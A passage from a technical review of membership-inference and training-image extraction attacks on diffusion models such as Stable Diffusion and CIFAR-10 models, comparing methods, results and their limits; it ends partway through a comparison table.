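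$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell^*;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\ell^*;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})} .$$

A ratio above 1 favours membership, and the attacker can require a higher ratio to reduce false positives. An error of 0.082 would then be good evidence that the street image was a member, even though the sky image's error is far lower whether or not it was a member.

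Carlini and colleagues applied LiRA to 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, so about eight models had trained on any given image. They measured every model's error on every image at all 1,000 timesteps. The attack worked best between $t$ = 50 and 300. At $t$ = 100, it identified 71% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%. The same attack on leading image classifiers identifies fewer than 20%. Diffusion models often train for much longer, which may explain part of the gap.

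Carlini and colleagues strengthened the attack in two ways. Because the error depends on the noise sample, they averaged it over 20 samples instead of using one. They also measured the error on the mirrored version of each image, because their models had trained on mirrored copies as well. Together, these changes raised the true positive rate from 7% to 44% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The hardest images to classify all had duplicates in CIFAR-10. A model may have trained on the duplicate but not on the image itself, and it is then unclear whether the image should count as a training image.

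Carlini and colleagues also attacked the models at different stages of training. As image quality improved, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%, and they warn that better models may be less private. But the models producing better images had also trained for longer. In a related measurement, the rate was 5% after the model had processed 5 million training examples and 99% after 102 million, or about 200 and 4,080 passes through its 25,000 training images. These results are therefore little evidence about a model that improves by training on more images instead of repeating the same ones.

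### Why very low and very high noise both fail

Carlini and colleagues suggest that denoising is too easy at low noise and too hard at high noise. This makes sense for recovering the image, but predicting the noise is easier at high noise, because a model can get close to the right answer by repeating its almost purely noisy input. Repeating the input works equally well for members and non-members, so the errors still reveal little about membership.

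The ideal denoiser would behave differently at low noise. Its error on a member falls to zero. For a non-member whose nearest training image is at distance $D$, the error approaches

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,D^2,$$

which keeps growing as the noise falls. The best attack on an ideal denoiser would therefore use as little noise as possible. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, reach the same conclusion, but found that attacks on real networks tend to work best at low noise, though not the lowest. They attribute this to the ideal denoiser's abrupt jumps, which real networks do not reproduce well.

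Membership inference works best at a lower timestep than the $t$ = 250 used to test reconstruction in the unlearning studies, even though $t$ = 250 already leaves too much of the image in the input for that test (see the previous section). LiRA can use a lower timestep because it compares the model's error with a baseline. At $t$ = 100, a model will return nearly the same picture whether or not it trained on it, but LiRA detects the small difference in error that remains. A positive result at $t$ = 100 does not mean that the model could reproduce the image from heavier noise.

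### Hiding half of the image

Carlini and colleagues also ran a reconstruction test with the kind of control that the unlearning studies lacked. They hid the left half of a CIFAR-10 image and had a model fill it in (inpainting). They used RePaint, which starts the hidden half from pure noise and reinserts a suitably noised copy of the visible half at each step. The hidden half therefore starts with nothing of the original, unlike the input to a noise-and-denoise test, though the visible half can still give clues, such as the height of a horizon.

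For each image, they generated 5,000 completions and had to choose the best without looking at the hidden half. They scored each completion $\hat{x}$ by comparing two denoising errors at $t$ = 100:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{target}}(\hat{x})}{\ell_{\text{shadow}}(\hat{x})} .$$

The ratio is the denoising error of the model under attack divided by that of a shadow model that had not trained on the image. A low ratio means that the model under attack denoises the completion unusually well. Dividing by the shadow model's error discounts completions that any model would denoise easily. The researchers kept the ten best completions and measured their average distance from the original.

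They did this for 100 images, using models trained with and without each one. The chosen completions were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on it. For one picture of a bird, with the central 60% of its pixels hidden, the ratio of the target model's error to the shadow model's error predicted the distance from the original better than the target model's error alone. The ratio brought no significant improvement for a model that had not trained on the bird.

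Both kinds of model were given the same visible pixels, so general skill at completing pictures cannot explain the difference. This makes the inpainting test better evidence of memorisation than a high similarity score from $t$ = 250. However, the experiment was small and used 32-by-32-pixel images, and an attacker would need a second model known not to have been trained on the image.

*Model Will Tell* (2024) uses a similar idea to test whether an image was in the training set. The test damages an important area of the image, has the diffusion model restore it, and compares the result with the original.

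### Attacks without shadow models

Shadow models are impractical for large systems. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, and LiRA needs several such models. Much of the later research is on cheaper baselines or measurements that need less calibration.

Like LiRA, *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) uses a separate standard for each image. It trains small networks on non-members to predict the error a given image would normally have. An image whose error is well below that prediction is probably a member.

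SecMI, the attack proposed in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023), uses the deterministic inversion described earlier to take the image to about $t$ = 100. It then moves the image one step further towards noise and one step back. The result should be closer to the version at $t$ = 100 for a training image than for other images. Since SecMI adds no random noise, it avoids the variation between noise samples that Carlini and colleagues had to average away. A related attack, PIA, compares the model's noise prediction for the clean image with its prediction for a noised version at about $t$ = 200.

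SecMI and PIA need the model's intermediate predictions, which most commercial services do not reveal. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, need only an image-to-image tool. Their attack, ReDiffuse, submits the same image several times, averages the outputs and compares the average with the original. It is a repeated noise-and-denoise test. Suppose the outputs differ from the original by a consistent error $b$ plus random variation of total variance $v$. The average of $n$ outputs then has an expected squared distance from the original of

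$$\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{v}{n} .$$

Averaging removes the random part of the error and leaves the consistent part, which Li and colleagues expect to be smaller for training images. Setting the attack's threshold still requires comparable images that the model was not trained on.

Rao and Qu (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, reduced the test to one evaluation of the model, in which they measure only the size of the predicted noise. In an ideal denoiser, this size reflects the distance between the input and a weighted average of nearby training images. The distance is close to zero if the input is a training image far from all the others.

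This can fail when a non-member lies between training images. In the earlier example with one black and one white pixel, a mid-grey pixel is exactly their average, so the predicted noise is zero and the grey pixel looks like a member. Do and Alabi add a second term to catch such cases. If $Y$ is a training image drawn with the ideal denoiser's weights, then, leaving out a scaling factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-x\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[Y]-x\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(Y).$$

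The first term is the distance from the average, and the second measures how spread out the contributing images are. For the grey pixel, the first is 0 and the second is 1. Do and Alabi estimate the second term by nudging the input in random directions and recording how the model's prediction changes.

On a CIFAR-10 model, Do and Alabi's attack found 31% of members at a 1% false-positive rate with two evaluations, and 51% with 31 evaluations, compared with 6.6% for the ordinary denoising error. These figures are not directly comparable with LiRA's 71%, which came from other models. Do and Alabi avoid shadow models, but they choose the timestep, threshold and term weights using images whose membership they already know, which a real attacker may not have.

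### Large models and matched comparisons

Most of these attacks look much weaker on large models. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. The CIFAR-10 results come from Do and Alabi. Dubiński and colleagues report the averages over eight models trained on ImageNet or COCO (a collection of captioned photographs). The Stable Diffusion 1.5 results come from Liang and You's *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024).

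| Attack | CIFAR-10 model | Eight ImageNet and COCO models | Stable Diffusion 1.5, non-members from COCO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, non-members from LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | 6.6% | 1.6% | – | – |
| SecMI | 10.5% | 1.5% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| PIA | 14.2% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 1.3% |

The last two columns are for the same model. Earlier studies had taken members from LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, and non-members from COCO. The two collections contain different kinds of pictures, so an attack could score well by recognising which collection an image came from. When Liang and You took the non-members from LAION as well, SecMI and PIA fell almost to random guessing.

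To check how much the choice of images mattered, Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier to separate members from non-members without any access to Stable Diffusion. On new pictures from LAION and COCO, it flagged 90% of members and 12% of non-members. If a membership test does no better than such a classifier, its results are not evidence that it detects anything about the model.

Training length is the other main difference. Liang and You note that earlier tests used small models that had seen each image hundreds of times, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 made about one pass through roughly 600 million images. They also tested Kohaku-XL, a model fine-tuned for one pass on 5.2 million comic images, with members and non-members drawn at random from the same collection. At a 1% false positive rate, SecMI again identified about 1% of members.

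Attacks that train a classifier on the model's gradients (the changes to its weights that would reduce its error on an image) did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One flagged 70% of members but also 27% of non-members. On Kohaku-XL, its rates were 57% and 42%, only slightly better than chance. The non-members for Stable Diffusion came from a part of LAION with translated captions, so some of the attack's apparent success on that model may be due to a remaining difference between the groups.

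Do and Alabi's newer attack may be a partial exception. On an ImageNet model that generates 256-by-256-pixel images, it identified 15% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.6% using the denoising error. But the non-members came from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected years after ImageNet. They tried to follow the original procedure, but small differences between the two sets of photographs could still help an attack. Do and Alabi do not report how well a classifier could separate the two sets without access to the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 15% reflects membership.

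Neither Liang and You nor Dubiński and colleagues ran LiRA with full-size shadow models. Their results show that attacks that need less compute fail on individual images, but an attacker with much more compute might do better.

### Testing a whole collection

A signal too weak to identify one image may still be detectable across many. If members' scores were on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members', and both followed normal distributions, an attack with a 1% false positive rate would find only 1.3% of members. But the average of many scores varies much less than a single score. With about 1,100 images in each group, the expected difference between the averages would be just large enough to be significant at the 1% level.

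Dubiński and colleagues use this principle to test whether a model trained on someone's collection. The owner supplies published images, which may have been in the training set, and similar unpublished images, which could not have been. The method combines several membership scores for each image and tests whether the published images score higher. One of the most useful scores comes from replacing the most influential fifth of the noised latent with random noise and measuring how well the model fills it in, much as in the inpainting attack.

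The test needed from 70 published images, for a text-to-image model trained on COCO, to 6,000, for one of the ImageNet models. When neither group contained training images, the test gave no significant result on average. For some models it still worked when more than half of the published images had not been in the training set. The main difficulty is finding suitable unpublished images. An artist's unused sketches, for instance, may differ from the finished work in ways unrelated to training, which could produce a false result.

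Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to remove that requirement and to estimate what fraction of a collection a model was trained on. They use another kind of image generator to make variations of the owner's pictures, which serve as artificial non-members. They also pass the originals through that generator's encoder and decoder, so that both groups contain similar traces of processing.

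With 1,000 images, the estimates for four autoregressive models, which generate a picture piece by piece, were off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points. For the one diffusion model tested, the average error was 22 to 28 points, depending on the statistical method. Always answering "half" would give an average error of about 25 points if the true fractions were evenly spread. With genuine non-members, the diffusion model's error fell to between 7 and 10 points, so most of the error seems to come from using artificial non-members.

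## What did Carlini et al. extract from Stable Diffusion?

In their attack on Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues used captions from the training set as prompts and started every run from pure noise rather than a noised training image. They consulted the training images only afterwards, to check what they had found, whereas a membership test begins with an image the tester already has.

### What counted as a copy

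Extraction, as defined earlier, requires an output within a set distance, δ, of the training image. For Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues used the normalised pixel distance and set δ to 0.15. This is a typical error of about 38 levels on the 255-level scale, so a copy could differ visibly in colour or contrast and still count. Many copies were much closer, and the examples they printed are all within 0.05 of the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

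Another definition takes account of duplicates. An image $x$ is eidetically memorised at level $k$ if it is extractable and the training set $X$ contains at most $k$ images that close to it:

$$\#\{\hat{x}\in X : \ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta\}\le k .$$

The count includes $x$ itself, so $k$ = 1 means the model reproduces a training picture that has no duplicates. Low values of $k$ matter most for privacy, because a picture with hundreds of copies online is usually public already. To count duplicates, Carlini and colleagues lowered δ to 0.1, which still caught almost all small changes such as recompression.

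Both definitions cover only near-copies. They exclude a new picture of a real person, like the one of Obama mentioned earlier, even though it could also harm that person's privacy.

### From captions to copies

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million parameters, and its training set held 160 million images. Trying every caption would have taken too much computation, so Carlini and colleagues focused on duplicated images, which models are far more likely to memorise. Finding the duplicates by comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have meant about 13 quadrillion comparisons of 786,432 numbers each, so they first reduced each image to 512 numbers with CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all.

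Carlini et al. then picked out likely copies without looking at the training images. For each caption, they compared the 500 pictures with one another, using the 16-tile method described earlier. If at least ten pictures were all nearly identical to one another, they flagged the group as a probable copy. They chose this threshold by hand to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

Each run starts from its own random noise, so a caption such as "a woman at a lectern", which fits countless pictures with different faces, poses and lighting, should produce different pictures. Many runs will end on nearly the same pixels only if the model strongly favours one picture for that caption. A model that has memorised the picture does this, as does the ideal denoiser when a caption belongs to a single image. One matching pair would be weaker evidence of memorisation than many matches, since 500 pictures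 form 124,750 pairs and a few may match by chance.

Even a large group of similar pictures does not prove that the model memorised a training image. A caption for a simple logo leaves little room for variation, and a model may generate the same picture repeatedly even though it is not in the training set, like the spurious images described earlier. Carlini and colleagues therefore still had to compare the flagged pictures with the training set.

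The rule also misses occasional copying. If a caption produces the copy in 1% of runs, 500 runs will give five copies on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about 3%. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, report copies that appeared fewer than ten times, including some that appeared only once.

### What the searches found

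Carlini and colleagues ran similar searches on Imagen and on small models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of distinct training images they recovered in each search.

| Model | Search | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most-duplicated images, 500 runs per caption | 94, or 107 with a check by eye |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual images | 0 |
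| Imagen | 1,000 most-duplicated images, 500 runs per caption | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual images | 3 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 diffusion models | about a million pictures in total, no prompts | 1,280 |
| Two ready-made CIFAR-10 diffusion models | about a million pictures each | 232 and 301 |
| Five ready-made CIFAR-10 GANs | about a million pictures each | 49 to 150 |

On Stable Diffusion, 94 images met the 0.15 definition. Carlini and colleagues also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye and found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. Their preprint gives the total as 109, and Yarkoni and colleagues repeat that number.

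Carlini and colleagues ranked the groups by how closely their pictures agreed and identified 50 memorised images without a false positive. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although 100 copies are less than one in a million of its images. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

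Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced a training image from only part of its caption. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a copy of the portrait captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", at a distance of 0.031 from the original.

### Imagen and unusual images

Imagen reproduced 23 of 1,000 images, or 2.3%, while Stable Diffusion reproduced 94 of 350,000, or about 0.03%. These rates come from different samples, though Carlini and colleagues take them as clear evidence that Imagen memorises more. The Imagen search covered only the most duplicated images, which are the most likely to be reproduced. If just 23 of Stable Diffusion's 94 images were among its own 1,000 most duplicated, the two models would have the same rate on that group.

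The search for unusual images is better evidence of a difference between Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Carlini and colleagues scored each training image by the average distance between its CLIP embedding and those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the images with the highest scores. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 they tried. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000, though it would have reproduced about 60 at Imagen's rate. They suggest that Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set explain the result. Because the models differ in all three ways, the experiment cannot show which mattered.

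The three images extracted from Imagen had no duplicates in the training set, which makes them more troubling for privacy than the 94 extracted from Stable Diffusion.

### Small models and GANs

The CIFAR-10 models take no captions, so Carlini and colleagues generated 65,536 pictures from each of 16 models and compared every picture with the training set. They describe this as a check on what the models had memorised, not as a realistic attack. Sharma and Martiniani also point out that the method needed a searchable training set and several models.

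A fixed distance did not work on such small pictures. With a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but about as close to many others. Another picture was 0.07 from its nearest match and more than 0.2 from almost everything else, which is much better evidence of copying. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a relative distance. For a generated picture $\hat{x}$, its nearest training image $x$, and the set $S$ of the 50 nearest training images, it is

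$$\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{0.5\cdot\frac{1}{50}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)} .$$

A value of 1 means that the nearest image is half as far away as the average of the 50. This method found 1,280 distinct images, or 2.5% of CIFAR-10. That total combines the results from 16 models, each trained on a different random half of the dataset. The two ready-made models, trained on all of CIFAR-10, each reproduced 0.5% to 0.6% of its images.

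For comparison, Carlini and colleagues also tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN has a generator network that makes pictures and a discriminator network that is trained against it to distinguish those pictures from real ones. The generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's output, whereas a diffusion model is trained directly to restore the training images.

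The diffusion models reproduced more images than any of the GANs. In the closest comparison, StyleGAN-ADA reproduced 150 and a diffusion model from OpenAI with the same FID of 2.9 reproduced 301. Carlini and colleagues also conclude that better generators tend to memorise more. The GAN results support this only loosely, because one GAN with an FID of 4.6 reproduced 57 images and another with a much worse FID of 11.3 reproduced 95.

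GANs and diffusion models often copied the same images. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 images, and 244 of these were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models reproduced. About ten would have overlapped by chance. Some images therefore seem easy for very different kinds of model to memorise.

### How to read the number 94

The 94 extracted images don't show how often Stable Diffusion copies its training data. Dividing 94 by the 160 million training images gives about one in 1.7 million, which critics can use to call the problem negligible, but this assumes that the model had memorised none of the images whose captions the attack never tried. Dividing by the 350,000 captions it did try gives about one in 3,700, which is probably too high for ordinary images because the attack chose those most likely to be reproduced.

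The result also depends heavily on what counts as copying. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* sampled 9,000 captions at random from 12 million images used in the last stage of Stable Diffusion's training, and generated one picture from each. In Yarkoni and colleagues' comparison, it found 170 copies, or 1.9%, about 70 times the rate in the 350,000-caption search. But it used a looser measure that also counts partial copies, and its sample was not typical of the whole training set, because its images had about 11 copies each.

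Carlini and colleagues reply that they were measuring the worst case. They see the attack mainly as a way to measure how much a model leaks to someone who knows the training captions, which can be useful for an audit even if no real attacker would use it. An average rate is of little use to someone whose photograph is among the 94. They also note that captions can be easy to guess in some sensitive collections, such as medical images labelled in a standard format.

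This is a good defence of the method and answers the claim that a low average makes a model safe. But it doesn't make the Stable Diffusion result evidence about private photographs. The extracted images were already public, most had many duplicates, and the one search aimed at unusual images recovered nothing. The three images from Imagen are more relevant to private data.

### Copies of part of an image

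Later researchers wanted more examples of copying than the first search had provided. LAION had withdrawn its dataset, so Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, developed a search that did not need it. They looked for prompts that strongly change the model's first noise prediction, using the score

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_T, p, T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T, \varnothing, T)\rVert ,$$

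where $p$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ an empty one. Starting from a blank sentence, their program repeatedly picked a position, asked a language model for plausible words to put there, and chose among them at random, favouring those with a high score. For each promising prompt they generated 100 pictures, looked for groups of at least 20 similar ones, and ran a reverse image search on the web. A person then checked the matches.

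The search took about two hours on one GPU per image found. Hong and colleagues also varied known prompts to find others that produce the same images. Their collection has 3,000 prompts for 151 images in Stable Diffusion 1, and 1,500 prompts for 55 images in Stable Diffusion 2. Finding a matching picture on the web does not prove that it was in the training set, though a close copy of an older picture is hard to explain otherwise.

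Most of these cases are not copies in Carlini and colleagues' sense. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) re-examined the 61 Stable Diffusion 1 images from MemBench that were still available. Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures generated from their prompts were pixel-level copies, and those reproduced just five images. Most of the other copying was of layout.

They also tested whether each of the 61 images came back more faithfully than an ordinary training image would. For image $i$, the score $s_i$ was the median SSCD similarity between the image and the pictures generated from its prompts. They computed the same score for 300 control images, which also had many duplicates but which the model had not memorised, and calculated

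$$p_i = \frac{1+\#\{\text{controls with a score of at least } s_i\}}{301} .$$

After a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 36 of the 61 images passed. When Majhi and Bagchi used each image's highest score instead of its median, about 46 passed, so the model seems to copy some images only occasionally.

The choice of controls mattered. If an image counted as memorised whenever pictures generated from its caption resembled it more than they resembled random images, 596 of 2,365 control images would have counted, because a caption describes its own image better than it describes a random one.

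Whether a partial copy is harmful depends on which part the model copied. Copying a familiar wallpaper pattern matters less than copying somebody's artwork in front of it. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the foreground from the background in each generated picture and in a training image. They compare the whole pictures first, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, and the first close match determines whether they class the generated picture as a verbatim copy, a foreground copy or a background copy. If they find no close match, they class it as not a copy.

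Di and colleagues applied this to Webster's 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 20 pictures per prompt, some prompts produced matches to as many as 17 different training images. The search for ten near-identical pictures works poorly in such cases, because the copies may not resemble one another. The researchers also tested several ways of altering the model to stop it copying. Most removed over 90% of the verbatim copies, but many foreground copies remained.

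Yarkoni and colleagues found that everyday wording can trigger partial copying. They collected 108 phrases from shopping sites, such as "area rug" and "unisex t-shirt", and added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue". From 11,400 generated pictures, they identified 67 templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 of the kind Webster had found. Print-on-demand shops produce many such product photographs by placing different artwork on one picture. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, although the prompt named nobody.

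### Newer image models

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests only template copies on Stable Diffusion 2.0 because Webster found so few exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2. Kim and No (2026) find in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1.

Layouts survived better when Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts already known to cause copying. Of the 1,576 pictures generated, 1,184 copied some image on their list of candidates. But no candidate image passed their test when they compared it only with pictures generated from its own prompt. Many training images shared each layout, so it couldn't be traced to a single original.

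There is less evidence about later models. Di and colleagues ran Webster's 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and found little copying, but they caution that each version may have memorised different prompts. Yarkoni and colleagues reused phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and still got recognisable templates from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX-schnell and Midjourney 6.1, though the copying was weaker. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a beach-towel advertisement but kept the pose of the person in it. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorised.

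Kim and No say that nobody had yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX systematically. Verified examples of memorisation are also scarce for Stable Diffusion XL, so *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) created its own by training that model further on 51 of Webster's images and captions. Most tests of newer models reuse prompts found by searching older ones. These tests can show that some copying persists, but they would miss images that only the newer model has memorised.

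## Can training images be recovered without having them first?

Carlini and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion used captions from the training set, and the noise-and-denoise test normally starts from a training image. The test would become an extraction attack if it could start from an unrelated picture or pure noise and still produce a training image.

Adding noise to a picture and denoising it once is a poor way to recover unknown training images. With light noise the model returns the starting picture, and with heavy noise it generates a nearly new one. Sharma and Martiniani therefore repeat the process thousands of times.

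### Cyclic denoising

In cyclic denoising, each cycle adds noise to an image, denoises it fully, and passes the result to the next cycle. The idea comes from physics, where repeatedly shearing a disordered solid can bring it into an arrangement that further shearing no longer changes. The strength of the shearing affects which arrangements the solid can reach. Shearing strength corresponds here to the amplitude $\gamma$, the fraction of the sampler's steps that each cycle runs. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, $\gamma$ = 0.86 means 43 steps, or a starting timestep of about 850, where the original image's coefficient in the noised image is only about 0.15.

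Sharma and Martiniani ran the model without a prompt, using a sampler that adds fresh noise. They started from ten ImageNet validation photographs, ten pictures the model had generated, and ten samples of pure noise, and ran 10,000 cycles from each. After each cycle they measured the cosine similarity between the latents of the new image and the previous one. When the similarity stayed near 1 for many cycles, the picture had almost stopped changing, and they looked at what it showed.

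At amplitudes of 0.1 to 0.4, the runs ended in flat colours, saturated patterns or simple shapes. A few ended in stripes that drifted across the frame and returned to the same position after a fixed number of cycles. At moderate amplitudes, the runs produced brand logos and the placeholders that websites show when a photograph is missing.

Higher amplitudes produced furnished rooms and product photographs, such as backpacks and a golf bag. One run at 0.86 began with an ImageNet photograph and settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. It then moved to a room with a white couch and stayed there for about as long. Another run, at 0.74, did not settle and drifted among portraits, then sofas, then catalogue pictures. At an amplitude of 1, each cycle gave a nearly independent picture.

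The three kinds of starting point gave almost the same curve of stability against amplitude, and the same images appeared with all three. This suggests the results depend mainly on the model, not on where a run begins.

The CIFAR-10 experiment ran a publicly released model from 50 starting points, all of them CIFAR-10 training images. At an amplitude of 0.39, one run settled on a car that Carlini and colleagues had also extracted, then moved to its mirror image, probably because the model had trained on mirrored copies. Although this run did not just return its input, only the Stable Diffusion experiment shows the method working without any training images.

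### How much the method finds

For Stable Diffusion, Sharma and Martiniani checked the pictures with reverse image search and listed 11 matches, but this method cannot confirm that an image was in the training set. The evidence is better for the two rooms, because *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* had already traced them to duplicated training images.

They do not estimate what share of the memorised images the method finds, and they present their examples as a selection. They also do not compare the method with ordinary sampling using the same amount of computation, although they describe the regions the method exposes as "largely inaccessible to standard sampling". Ten runs of 10,000 cycles at $\gamma$ = 0.86 take as many network evaluations as generating 86,000 pictures by ordinary sampling. The two rooms were already among the images that Stable Diffusion copies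 most often, so ordinary sampling without a prompt might have found them too.

According to Kang and colleagues' result on repeated passes, a long enough run on an exact model should not favour memorised images unless it gets stuck in one group of images. Real networks are not exact, as the collapse into blank frames shows, so cycling may favour some images over others. Cycling also makes memorised images easier to notice, because a picture that stays for 2,000 cycles stands out more than the same picture appearing occasionally among thousands of others.

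The attack needs the sampler-level control described earlier. An image-to-image service offers a rough version of this control, but one run would take 10,000 requests. The main model tested dates from 2022, and nobody appears to have reported results for a newer one.

### Removing the prompt

Sharma and Martiniani also tested whether images found with a prompt remain stable without it. They cycled at an amplitude of 0.78 with prompts for five images already known to be memorised, and with one guessed prompt, "Abbey Road album cover". The known prompts produced sharp copies, but the guessed one produced a crude zebra crossing that changed slightly each cycle and never became the actual cover.

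They then removed the prompt and ran another 1,000 cycles, with five runs per prompt. The photograph of Ann Graham Lotz lasted throughout in four of its five runs, as did the image from a headline about Prince. The image from a headline about Aretha Franklin lasted in only one run, and those from headlines about Netflix and the footballer Freddy Adu lasted in none. The Abbey Road picture faded fastest, within a few cycles.

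Overall, the image lasted in 9 of the 25 runs on known memorised images, so an image that fades without its prompt may still be memorised. It is harder to judge whether lasting is good evidence of memorisation, because the only comparison was one guessed prompt.

### Does stability prove memorisation?

A stable picture is not necessarily a training image. The blank frames were stable, for example. Pham and colleagues also found stable spurious states in small models, and suggest that such states may exist in Stable Diffusion too. A blank frame is easy to rule out, but a spurious picture of a handbag could be as sharp and stable as a memorised one, and runs could reach it from many starting points. Sharma and Martiniani do not report how many stable pictures had no match on the web, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

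It is more informative to ask how much noise a picture can withstand. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measure this with a related loop that adds no noise. They choose a noise level $\sigma$, treat the image as if it contained that much noise, and feed the model's one-step estimate back in repeatedly:

$$x_{k+1} = D_\sigma(x_k).$$

The critical scale $\sigma_c$ is the highest noise level at which the sequence stays close to the original image. With an ideal denoiser, every training image is stable at a low enough $\sigma$, so stability at low noise does not single out the images a model is likely to reproduce. In the simplest case, an image makes up a small fraction $\theta$ of the training set and everything else lies at a single point a distance $d$ away. Its critical scale is then about

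$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\theta)}} .$$

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only a few percent.

To test this on a trained network, López Amado and colleagues repeated 64 images between 2 and 800 times in CIFAR-10. The median critical scale was 0.137 for unseen images and 0.142 for training images that appeared once, both equivalent to about $t$ = 40 on the linear schedule. For images repeated at least eight times, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43, or about $t$ = 270 to 330. In a model trained without the repeats, the same 64 images had critical scales between 0.12 and 0.27, so the difference came from the training, not the images themselves. Going from 8 to 800 copies raised the critical scale by a factor of 1.38, close to the 1.4 that the formula gives.

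Cyclic denoising needs a comparison of this kind. An attacker could compute the critical scale of an image found by cycling, but a spurious state might also score highly. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the critical scale ranked exactly copied images above ordinary training images 92% of the time, but partly copied ones only 70% of the time. Measuring how much the caption changed the critical scale at each location raised both figures above 99%, but this method requires the caption as well as the image.

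Another experiment in the same paper suggests that sampling misses some memorised images. López Amado and colleagues added unusual images, including coloured handwritten digits, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and generated 100,000 samples from each of two models. No added image was reproduced unless it had appeared about eight times in training. But the critical scale flagged 88% of the digits that were never reproduced, with the cut-off set to wrongly flag 5% of similar digits that the model had not trained on. An isolated image can have a basin of its own that generation almost never enters. Cyclic denoising might find such images, but it could also miss them because its runs have to reach the basin too.

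### Steering towards training images

Other attacks change the reverse process so that it is more likely to produce a training image. At each step, the attacker adjusts the predicted noise to favour some property $y$ of the final picture:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the steering. The attacker has to choose a $y$ that makes copies more likely.

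In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use labels derived from the model's own outputs. They generate many pictures, group similar ones into about 100 clusters and discard the looser clusters. Then they train a classifier to recognise the remaining clusters in noisy images, and use it to steer new runs towards a randomly chosen cluster. A dense cluster may have formed around a memorised image, so steering towards it should produce more copies of that image. For Stable Diffusion, they fine-tune the model on the cluster labels instead of training a separate classifier. The attacker needs the model's weights and a ready-made network for comparing pictures, but no captions or training images.

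Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, steer generation with a membership test. At selected steps, they apply PIA (described earlier) to the one-step estimate and adjust the run so that the estimate looks more like a training image to the test. This alone produced poor pictures that the test still scored as training images, so they average the signal over four altered versions of each estimate, for instance with shifted colours or a piece cut out. The main version needs the model's weights and recovered 141 CIFAR-10 images. Another version recovered 118 using only the membership scores of slightly altered inputs, though computing those scores still requires the model's noise predictions.

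The table compares each attack with its best result without steering. The SIDE counts are its reported percentages multiplied by the number of pictures generated.

| Attack | Model trained on | Pictures generated | Training images matched | Without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 76 | 42 |
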